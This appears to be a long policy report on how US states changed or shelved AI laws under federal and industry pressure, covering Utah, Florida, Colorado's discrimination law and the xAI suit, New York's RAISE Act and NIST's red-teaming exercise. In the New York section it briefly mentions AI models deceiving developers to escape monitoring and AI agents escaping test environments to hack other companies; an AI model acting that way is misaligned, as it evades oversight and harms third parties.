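Maldonado was worried about Utah's HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, wanted to make frontier developers publish plans for safety and child protection and to protect employees who report safety concerns. The bill resembled a law California passed in 2025.

White House officials spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop HB 286, according to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill*. A source told Axios that the officials proposed no changes that would make the bill acceptable. On 12 February the White House sent the Republican leader of Utah's Senate a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The one-sentence memo calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda", and gives no legal reason.

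Days later, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* reported that House Speaker Mike Schultz promised further study and said he understood the administration's concerns.

Virginia's legislators were responding to a warning addressed to every state, so their retreat was closer to anticipatory chill. In Utah, a White House memo opposed one specific bill, so if fear was the cause, this was response chill. The memo mentions no punishment, and opposition alone is ordinary lobbying. But legislators may have read it as a threat because the White House had recently ordered agencies to sue states and look for grants to withhold. Utah's Republicans may also have worried about losing Trump's support at the next election, though none of them is on record as saying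 so.

In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, proposed a bill he called an AI "Bill of Rights". It would have given parents control over their children's use of companion chatbots and required companies to tell customers when they were talking to an AI. The state House refused to advance it. The speaker, Daniel Perez, also a Republican, said Trump had made clear that the federal government should be in charge of regulating AI. DeSantis objected that the federal government wasn't acting.

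MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) counts both states as examples of direct political pressure on Republican allies, but that does not settle why the allies gave way. A speaker might shelve a bill out of loyalty, because he wants the president's policy to succeed, or out of fear that he will suffer otherwise, and he might give the same explanation in either case.

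Party loyalty explains the outcome in Florida at least as well as fear does. The reason Perez gave was about who should regulate AI, and he is not reported to have mentioned a lawsuit or a grant. He may also have had his own reasons to deny the governor a victory.

Loyalty alone explains Utah less well. According to Levy, the state required AI developers in 2026 to embed data in digital content so that people can tell whether AI made or altered it. A legislature that deferred to Trump on AI would probably not have done that. Republicans in other states also regulated AI, and nearly all of those in Illinois supported a bill requiring audits of frontier developers. This suggests that the White House's direct intervention stopped HB 286, but loyal legislators might have granted a direct request without fearing any consequences. It would help to know whether officials mentioned consequences in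 their private conversations with Fiefia. Without evidence that they did, anticipatory retreat is possible in Utah and Florida but not probable. It is easier to identify in Virginia, where the Democrats who shelved the bills had no party loyalty to Trump.

### The national picture

Most states kept passing AI laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 1,539 AI bills introduced in 2026 and 280 enacted, according to *The 2026 AI & Tech Policy Review* (Niparko, 2026). Levy concluded that the order seemed largely not to have restrained states, and quoted an expert at the Future of Privacy Forum who said that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more bills than the year before.

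Levy also found that lawmakers had turned from broad regulation to more targeted bills. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), written from the point of view of startups, describes the same change. This could be a national retreat, but legislators had good reason to try narrower bills whatever Trump did. Governors had already vetoed or otherwise blocked many of the broader ones because they thought them too hard on the industry.

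Bill counts cannot show whether the order weakened the bills' content, because a study committee and a strict safety rule each count as one law. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, observes that most state AI laws either are not very substantive or place no mandates on companies that build or use AI. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) reported that states enacted 136 AI bills in 2025, of which only 26 directly regulated AI companies. The total would still have been 136 if those 26 had only created study committees. Virginia looks active by this count because it passed several AI bills in the same session that it shelved its chatbot bills.

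Totals also vary by source. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), the nearest thing to a systematic study, counts 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, far fewer than the 280 in the later national count. Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, recorded only 38 new laws in the second half of 2025, so different definitions, rather than the later date, probably explain most of the gap.

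His comparison between years is more useful because the same centre did both counts. The total fell slightly, from 121 laws by 1 July 2025 to 109 a year later, but the number of states that had passed any fell from 39 to 29. Ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session, so that gap may since have narrowed.

Babwah Brennen then looked for signs that federal pressure had affected some states more than others. Party made little difference, since 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, against 69% under full Democratic control. States without a new law had more broadband money on average, $921 million against $742 million, as one would expect if the threat had worked, but California alone accounts for about half of that gap. If California passed an AI law, as observers expected, the averages would be about $874 million for states without a law and $780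 million for states with one. The article reverses these last two figures, but only the order given here is consistent with the first pair.

The comparison is a weak test. The averages imply a total of about $41 billion, nearly the whole programme, so they must measure each state's total grant rather than the leftover money that Trump threatened. The test also treats a state as unaffected if it passed any AI law, however mild.

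Babwah Brennen found that the subjects of the laws changed more. Two states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and 14 passed such laws or similar ones in the first half of 2026. States also passed more restrictions on data centres. The order's exceptions include child safety and data centres, and he suggests that the exceptions may have reduced its chilling effect, though he thinks both subjects would have attracted attention anyway. Broad protections against algorithmic discrimination collapsed almost completely. Few states took up frontier safety, and Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from California's and New York's laws.

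A stronger study would compare each bill's first draft with its final text, before and after December 2025, and relate the changes to the leftover broadband money each state stood to lose. Nobody appears to have done this yet. Such a study would still miss any bill that a legislator decided not to introduce.

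## Colorado replaces its AI discrimination law while a lawsuit is pending

Colorado replaced a law it had already passed, whereas Virginia and Utah had only shelved bills. In 2024 it became the first state to enact broad rules against discrimination by AI systems. Two years later, before those rules had taken effect, it replaced them with much weaker ones. Trump had criticised the Colorado law by name in his December 2025 order. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department both challenged the law in court in the month before its repeal. No judge ruled on the law, despite many reports that one had blocked it. Most of the replacement's content was public before anyone sued.

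| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs Senate Bill 24-205, which is to start on 1 February 2026 |
| August 2025 | Legislators move the start to 30 June 2026 |
| Autumn 2025 | Polis convenes a working group to revise the law |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs his order on state AI laws |
| 17 March 2026 | The working group publishes a draft replacement |
| 9 April | xAI sues |
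| 24 April | The Justice Department joins the suit, and all sides ask the court for a pause |
| 27 April | A magistrate judge grants the pause |
| 1 May | Legislators introduce the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189 |
| 14 May | Polis signs it |

### The 2024 law and its early critics

The 2024 law covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence decisions about someone's job, education, home, loan, insurance, health care or similar needs. It required developers of these systems and the "deployers" who use them to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects people.

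Reasonable care is a vague standard, so the law also set out specific steps. According to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a company that took them would be presumed to have used reasonable care. A deployer, for example, had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and review the system every year. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, and a violation carried a penalty of $20,000.

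Polis, a Democrat, signed the law reluctantly. In a signing letter quoted by The Colorado Sun, he wrote that anti-discrimination laws usually prohibit intentional conduct, but that this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". He urged legislators to re-examine that approach before the law took effect.

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists what Colorado's leaders said next, because their doubts helped the company's case. In June 2024 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had introduced the bill, announced that they wanted to revise it. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and several other officials asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. Weiser said in August that it was "really problematic" and needed fixing. Legislators tried and failed to agree on changes in the regular session of 2025 and again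 in a special session that August, when they settled for the delay to June 2026.

Polis then set up the working group, which included technology companies and consumer advocates. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended this, according to *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026). The group was already working on a compromise when Trump signed his order. Its March 2026 draft removed the impact assessments, the annual reviews and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. The main duty left was to tell people when a system had helped make a decision about them.

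### The constitutional claims

xAI sued Weiser in federal court three weeks after the draft appeared. It made four kinds of argument:

- Free speech. The law would force xAI to change what its chatbot, Grok, says on subjects such as racial justice, and to publish disclosures it would not otherwise make.
- Interstate commerce. The law would apply wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, so it would regulate work done entirely in other states. xAI has no office in Colorado.
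- Vagueness. Terms such as "high-risk" and "historical discrimination" were so unclear that the attorney general could enforce the law arbitrarily.
- Equal protection. The law exempted uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that the state was approving one kind of discrimination while banning another.

The Justice Department focused on equal protection. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), it argued that the law compelled discrimination, because a company liable for unequal results would adjust its system by race or sex to even them out. It also argued that the law's exemption for diversity permitted deliberate discrimination.

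The department's request to join the lawsuit was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Weiser did not oppose the request. He had little to gain from opposing it, because federal law entitles the government to join an equal protection case once the US attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The judge granted the request on that ground the same day.

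Brianna Titone, a state representative who had sponsored the 2024 law, told The Colorado Sun that it was about consequential decisions and had nothing to do with free speech. That is a reasonable answer to the claim about Grok's opinions, since a chatbot discussing racial justice is not making a hiring decision. It is a weaker answer to the claim about disclosures, which are speech whatever their subject. xAI had already failed to get a preliminary injunction against a California AI law, so its speech arguments were far from certain to win. The department's first argument, that regulating results was unconstitutional, may have been more awkward for Colorado, because the governor had objected to regulating results on policy grounds in 2024.

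### An order that both sides requested

On the day the Justice Department joined the case, it filed a joint motion with xAI and Weiser to suspend the deadlines. Their stated reason, quoted in StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit*, was that legislators might soon replace or amend the law. Weiser did not intend to write rules under the law until the legislative session ended, or to enforce it until the rules were finished.

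Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the motion three days later in a two-page stipulated order, *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026). The order gives practical reasons for the pause, such as saving the parties the cost of litigation. Chung did not consider whether the law was constitutional or whether xAI was likely to win, and xAI had not yet filed a motion for a preliminary injunction.

Much of the coverage missed this. NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026) has the error in its headline. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, called the order a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge grants to one side. The law firm McDermott described the agreement accurately in the body of *Colorado AI law in flux*, but under a headline saying a federal court had blocked enforcement. A legislator in another state who read only the headlines might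 reasonably have concluded that laws like Colorado's fail in court.

Under the agreement, xAI must file its motion for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. The attorney general may never investigate or penalise violations that occur before the court decides that motion or within 14 days afterwards. The wording does not limit this protection to xAI, although some lawyers described it that way. It also covers violations of any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, although no replacement had been introduced when Weiser made the agreement.

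This promise is a retreat before a ruling, but fear of the lawsuit is not the most likely reason for it. Weiser had threatened in December to sue the Trump administration to defend state law, and by September 2026 he had filed or joined 80 lawsuits against it, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado*. He had also wanted the AI law changed for nearly two years. Defending it in April would have meant spending public money on a law he disliked and that legislators were expected to rewrite within weeks. This explains why he gave up enforcing the old law, but not why he extended the promise to the new one. He may have accepted that term to avoid an immediate fight over an injunction.

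### The old and new duties

The replacement drops the requirement that companies prevent discrimination but still requires them to tell people about automated decisions. The table draws on the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the official summary of the 2024 law, and McDermott's comparison of the two laws.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty; older civil rights laws still apply |
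| Impact assessments | Required of deployers, with a yearly review of each system | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Consumer notice | When a system makes or substantially influences a decision | Before a system influences a decision; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | The main reasons, the system's contribution and the sources of data | A plain description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
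| Appeal and human review | Human review if technically feasible | Human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Time to cure violations | No fixed period, but a defence for companies that followed a recognised risk framework and took steps to find and correct violations | 60 days, until 2030 |

The first three changes matter most because they remove the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination. A rejected job applicant can learn from a notice that software ranked her application, but not that the software ranks women lower than men, since that only shows up across many applicants. The 2024 law would have required the employer to look for such patterns and report them. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told a Senate committee that the new one was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements".

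The two laws' human review requirements are harder to compare. The new condition looks easier to escape, because a company with the technical means to offer a review could still argue that the cost is commercially unreasonable. But the new law also specifies that the reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output.

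The law also still covers many systems. Unlike California's privacy rules, it applies even to software that guides or assists a human decision-maker, if the software has more than a trivial influence on the outcome. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the law has no exemption for small companies.

The 2024 law also required companies to tell people whenever they were dealing with an AI system. The replacement has no such general rule, but a separate law that Polis signed on 29 May requires chatbot operators to make this disclosure, estimate users' ages and have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

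### What the dates show about the cause

The lawsuit cannot explain most of the new law, because the March draft was written before xAI and the Justice Department went to court. Woodruff found the bill virtually identical to that draft except for the time companies have to cure a violation before the attorney general can act. The draft gave them up to 90 days, with no end date, which Rodriguez had compared to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". After the court filings, legislators made the text stricter by cutting the period to 60 days and ending the right to cure in 2030.

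The working group may have expected a lawsuit before xAI filed one, but its meetings were not fully public, so there is no record to check. The group could have written the same text without that fear, because business groups and the governor had been asking for something similar since 2024.

Trump's December order is a more plausible influence, since it came three months before the draft and attacked the Colorado law directly. Rodriguez told the committee that the new bill was "not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that". He described it as a response to the Trump administration's decision to "go a different direction on regulating AI", which gives this explanation some support, but he mainly blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent to influence AI policy.

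These remarks deserve more weight than his claim to Axios, when he introduced the bill, that it struck "an appropriate balance", because a Senate majority leader gains little from admitting that companies outspent him. But spending money to influence policy is lobbying rather than a threat. His comment about Trump came closer to naming a threat, though he mentioned neither a lawsuit nor the broadband grants that worried Virginia in the remarks Woodruff reported.

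Other evidence suggests that the order did not cause the change. Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* reported in December that Colorado's leaders intended to fix the law rather than give in to federal pressure. Titone said the order could not compel the state to stop. The working group already existed, and Polis and Weiser had requested the new start date of January 2027 seven months before Trump signed the order. Polis had also supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, so he likely wanted a weaker law regardless of the threat. The chatbot law shows that legislators were still willing to regulate AI companies, although the order's exceptions for child safety may have made that subject feel less risky.

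The order may still have affected how much the law's defenders conceded. In 2025 they refused a rewrite. By 2026 the federal government was openly hostile to their law, and they may have thought a weak law was the best they could keep. That would fit Rodriguez's tone, but a sponsor might also sound that way after losing to a governor of his own party and a well-funded industry.

The lawsuit could have affected whether the bill passed, though it did not shape the text. Legislators failed twice to reach agreement in 2025, then did so within two weeks in May 2026. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* reported that the sponsors thought repealing the old law would make the suit moot, leaving the court nothing to decide. The sponsors clearly had the case in mind and saw ending it as an advantage.

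However, the bill would have had a good chance without the suit. Legislators had a text that both sides had negotiated, which they lacked in 2025. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association both spoke in favor of the bill at the committee hearing on 5 May. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists many witnesses who wanted amendments, including the state Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Reports, but none who opposed the bill outright. The committee approved it 5–0.

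The rush at the end of the session is weak evidence that legislators panicked. Titone called it "par for the course" for a subject this complex, and legislators had also passed the 2024 law in under a month. The April agreement removed much of the urgency, because Weiser's promise not to enforce the law meant the state faced no early ruling. Legislators could also have postponed the start date a second time.

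Fear of the lawsuit probably explains little about the new law beyond some added momentum in May. The December order may have prompted an anticipatory retreat, and the main evidence for that is what Rodriguez said. But the governor and the industry had wanted the change since 2024, which better explains most of it.

### Whether the repeal bought safety

*xAI v. Weiser* is still open. As of mid-November 2026, the docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* listed only a lawyer's withdrawal since April, and the court had granted no relief. xAI was waiting for the final rules, as agreed.

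The attorney general must adopt those rules by 1 January 2027, when the new law takes effect. His office published a first draft on 11 August and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. The first draft would partly reverse the legislature's cuts. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), companies would have to give people the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, a requirement of the 2024 law that is missing from the text of the new one.

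Businesses soon objected. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of the October draft still went beyond the statute. He asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement is not binding. At the same hearing, consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules.

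As of 20 November the law was still due to take effect on 1 January, but the April agreement will probably delay enforcement. If Weiser adopts the rules on the last permitted day, xAI has until 29 January to file its motion, and the court will then need time to decide it. Companies that break the new law in the meantime appear to be safe from penalties.

The sponsors expected the repeal to end the lawsuit. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) suggested only that the changes might make some or all of the claims moot. McDermott expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too.

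The equal protection claims now look the weakest, because the new law contains neither the duty to prevent discrimination nor the exemption for diversity. The compelled speech argument could survive, since the law still requires notices and explanations. xAI could also repeat its argument that the law regulates companies outside Colorado.

But xAI may have trouble showing that the new law affects it. The law excludes general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. xAI could probably keep Grok outside the law by adding such a term. It might not want to, because its complaint describes recruiters using Grok to screen résumés and mortgage brokers using it to process documents.

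The repeal has therefore made a successful challenge less likely, but one is still possible. The federal government's criticism has also continued. In July, two months after Polis signed the replacement, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

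Colorado's 2024 law gave courts their best chance so far to decide whether a state can make companies prevent algorithmic discrimination. The suit may now end without a ruling on that question, or become a dispute about notices.

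## New York rewrites its frontier AI safety bill before signing it

New York's governor, the Democrat Kathy Hochul, negotiated a rewrite of her state's bill before signing it, whereas Colorado's governor signed a law he disliked and waited two years for legislators to replace it. In December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, with a weaker California law. Legislators won back part of what she had cut. She signed on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order on state AI laws.

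### The bill that the legislature passed

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. Both houses passed it on 12 June 2025, and IAPP reported that the Senate's vote was nearly unanimous.

The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. The definition also included models made by knowledge distillation (using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities) if the computing cost more than $5 million.

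Before releasing a frontier model, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and put safeguards in place against "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through crimes that an AI model commits without meaningful human involvement. The developer could not release the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included near misses, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), if they showed an increased risk of critical harm.

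Legislators had already made some cuts before the bill reached Hochul. In the days before the vote, they removed the requirement for yearly independent audits and the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier version, New York State Senate print 6953-A.

### How a New York governor can rewrite a bill

A New York governor can bargain over a bill after it has passed. By longstanding agreement, legislators hold a controversial bill until the governor asks for it, sometimes as late as December. The governor can then offer to sign it in return for "chapter amendments", which the legislature passes as a separate bill the next year. According to MultiState, no law obliges legislators to keep the deal, but none have dared to break it. Hochul has negotiated changes to about one in seven bills, more than any of her predecessors. The changes to the RAISE Act therefore do not by themselves show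 that something had frightened her.

The bill reached Hochul on 9 December, and she had until 20 December to act. One person who had read her proposed changes described her message to legislators as "Take it or leave it", according to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. The sponsors accepted changes because Hochul would probably have vetoed the bill otherwise. It is less clear why Hochul wanted the changes.

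### What she proposed instead

Hochul's text closely copied California's SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, 2025). SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, which the state can hold them to, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it is mainly a disclosure law and does not ban dangerous releases.

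The table compares the legislature's bill, Hochul's proposal and the final amendments. Hochul signed the amendments, New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026. The middle column relies on Lapowsky, whose sources had read the proposal, and on City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

| | Legislature's bill, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Amendments, March 2026 |
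|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the deadline starts to run | On a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Only once an incident has definitely occurred | On a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
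| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Distilled models | Count if the computing cost over $5 million | No special provision | No special provision |

The removal of the release ban is probably the most important change. Under the final law, a company whose tests show that a model is dangerous must publish a summary of the results, but it can still release the model unless its own framework forbids that. The fines are also small for the companies covered. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year, the threshold for the law's main duties.

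The switch from spending to revenue exempts a well-funded start-up that has trained a powerful model but sells little. Such a company must still report incidents, but the attorney general can fine only large developers. Dropping the distillation clause may have mattered less than one of Lapowsky's sources suggested. The source complained that it "let China off the hook", because the clause was meant to cover companies such as DeepSeek. But the June text covered a company that distilled models only if it had also spent $100 million in total on frontier models.

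### What legislators won back

The 72-hour deadline was the legislators' most visible success, but it applies to fewer incidents than it did in June. The theft of a model's weights now counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can still count without an injury if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

Legislators also won a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It registers large developers, charges them for the cost of oversight and can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's law gives its agency no such broad rulemaking power. A future governor could use the office to restore some of what Hochul removed. Companies' frameworks must also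 describe "in detail" how they handle risks, whereas Hochul's text would have let them describe their general approach.

The final law is stricter than the June bill in a few respects. It covers risks to more than 50 people instead of 100, and a model no longer has to cost $100 million to qualify as a frontier model, which will matter more as computing gets cheaper. Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country. That is plausible, since the main competing law was SB 53, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that New York lacks California's whistleblower protection. The amendments also delayed the law's start from March 2026 to 1 January 2027.

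### Possible reasons for the rewrite

Hochul sent her proposal to the legislature two days before Trump signed his order, and he had said publicly that week that he would sign it. She could therefore have been trying to avoid a federal lawsuit or a loss of funding, though a veto would have avoided both and she signed the bill. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues at Skadden wrote in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* that even the weakened law would probably attract a Justice Department suit.

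This explanation also fits the cuts poorly. The order targets some disclosure rules, but Hochul kept the bill's disclosures and removed the release ban. Still, copying California weakened the complaint that every state was writing different rules, so the order may have had some influence on the text. In public, at least, she treated the order as an opportunity to criticize the federal government, which is unlikely to hurt a Democrat in New York. On the day she signed, she wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

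A second possible threat came from Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Bores was running for Congress, and the group launched an ad against him and the RAISE Act the week Hochul sent her proposal. The primary was still months away, so Lapowsky suggested the group may also have wanted to influence the governor. One of her anonymous sources said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Hochul's spokesperson replied that campaign donations had no effect on government decisions and that the governor judged bills on their merits.

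Neither statement is strong evidence. The source had read Hochul's edits but is not reported to have known her reasons, and a spokesperson would deny the charge either way. Hochul also had a financial reason to stay on good terms with Bores, who had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign.

Ordinary lobbying explains the text better. AI companies had urged New York to follow SB 53 more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, and Hochul proposed almost exactly that. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in the state that year. But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the local industry group, preferred parts of the RAISE Act to SB 53. Hochul therefore went further than her own state's tech lobby had asked, which lobbying doesn't easily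 explain.

Hochul said she changed the bill for clarity and consistency. In her signing memo, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote this memo but also say that her amendments considerably reduced the bill's reach. Her complaint is partly justified for the release ban, because the bill never defined "unreasonable risk". The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* had objected that the missing definition gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion. But a lack of specificity cannot explain the lower fines, since the original $10 million figure was as specific as the $1 million that replaced it.

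Hochul may have wanted a single standard, which would explain the fines, the revenue threshold and the missing ban, since all three match California's law, SB 53. In a statement quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she said New York's law created a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states. The timing also fits, because SB 53 became law three months after New York's legislature voted, giving Hochul a model that the legislators had lacked. She may have wanted consistency for its own sake or because the industry asked for it, and she could have had either motive without fearing a legal or political threat.

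### Why the evidence is weaker than Virginia's

The case meets the test on timing, since the federal threat was public and no court had ruled. It also meets the test on the text, because the bill was weakened overall even though a few provisions became stricter. It fails the third test because no decision-maker cited a threat. In Virginia, by contrast, Cliff Hayes openly cited Trump's order and gave up two of his own bills. The only person who mentioned fear in New York was anonymous and was guessing that someone else was afraid.

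The fourth test also counts against a retreat. The goal of a common standard, which companies had promoted, explains nearly every change Hochul proposed, and she often rewrote bills. Anticipatory retreat is possible here but less likely than in Virginia. Records from inside the governor's office could change that assessment, particularly if they showed that her staff discussed the super PAC before choosing SB 53 as the replacement.

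### How the campaign against Bores ended

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. He had 35% to Micah Lasher's 39% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Leading the Future had spent roughly $8 million against him. In his concession speech, quoted in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, Bores said that some of the most powerful people on the planet had wanted "to make me an example".

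It is unclear whether the spending against Bores caused his loss. Lasher had the retiring congressman's support, and the field included a member of the Kennedy family. There was also more outside spending for Bores than against him, because Public First Action, a super PAC linked to Anthropic, spent around $11 million supporting him, according to the West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) argued that the result was neither a simple win for AI money nor a sign that future candidates would avoid supporting AI safety.

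The campaign could still deter other legislators, who may pay more attention to the $8 million than to the reasons for the loss. Leading the Future had raised over $100 million by then and taken sides in nearly 30 races. A sponsor elsewhere could not count on the kind of help Bores received. According to Fortune (2026), his was the only race so far in which both sides of the AI industry had fought each other.

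### The law since

The lawsuit that Skadden's lawyers expected had apparently not been filed by mid-November 2026. The Justice Department instead went to court over Colorado's law, and in August it backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI "nudify" tools (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). It may have held off on suing New York because a suit there alone would achieve little, since large developers already have similar duties in California.

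State officials are preparing to enforce the law. The new office opened registration on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). In September, Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility" and suggested that the state could look into requiring an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). She spoke after several AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, so the politics of regulation may have changed since she cut the release ban.

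Congress could still suspend the law. In June, two House members proposed a three-year preemption of state laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The preemption would probably cover the RAISE Act.

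## The US standards agency leaves an AI testing report unpublished

In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, helped to run an exercise in which volunteers tried to make AI systems misbehave. It did not publish the resulting report. Insiders told the magazine WIRED that NIST wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The safety measure in this case was information about how AI systems fail, rather than a rule. Anyone can compare the bill that New York legislators passed with the law that Hochul signed, but outsiders cannot make a similar comparison when an agency withholds a finished report.

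### Why NIST's guidance matters

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and built its reputation in the physical sciences. It is part of the Commerce Department and does not regulate anyone. In 2023 President Joe Biden asked it to monitor the growth of AI and test its safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), and NIST then set up an AI Safety Institute.

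The agency also writes a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and describes what makes a system trustworthy, including security, privacy and control of harmful bias. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency added a profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024 that covers the risks of generative AI and suggests responses.

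This guidance is voluntary, but other authorities build on it, so a flaw in NIST's text can spread well beyond the agency. Colorado's 2024 law offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised risk framework such as NIST's. In a keynote on NIST's AI programmes, Schlenoff described how the agency helps other federal bodies use the framework to carry out White House guidance. The slides quoted IBM's view that the United States should use the framework to bring its allies' AI policies closer to its own.

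### The October 2024 exercise

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. In August 2024, Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reported that NIST and Humane Intelligence, an AI ethics nonprofit, were recruiting people to find flaws in AI office software. The first round was online and open to any adult living in the United States. It was part of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme NIST designed to examine applications through model testing, red teaming and trials under regular use.

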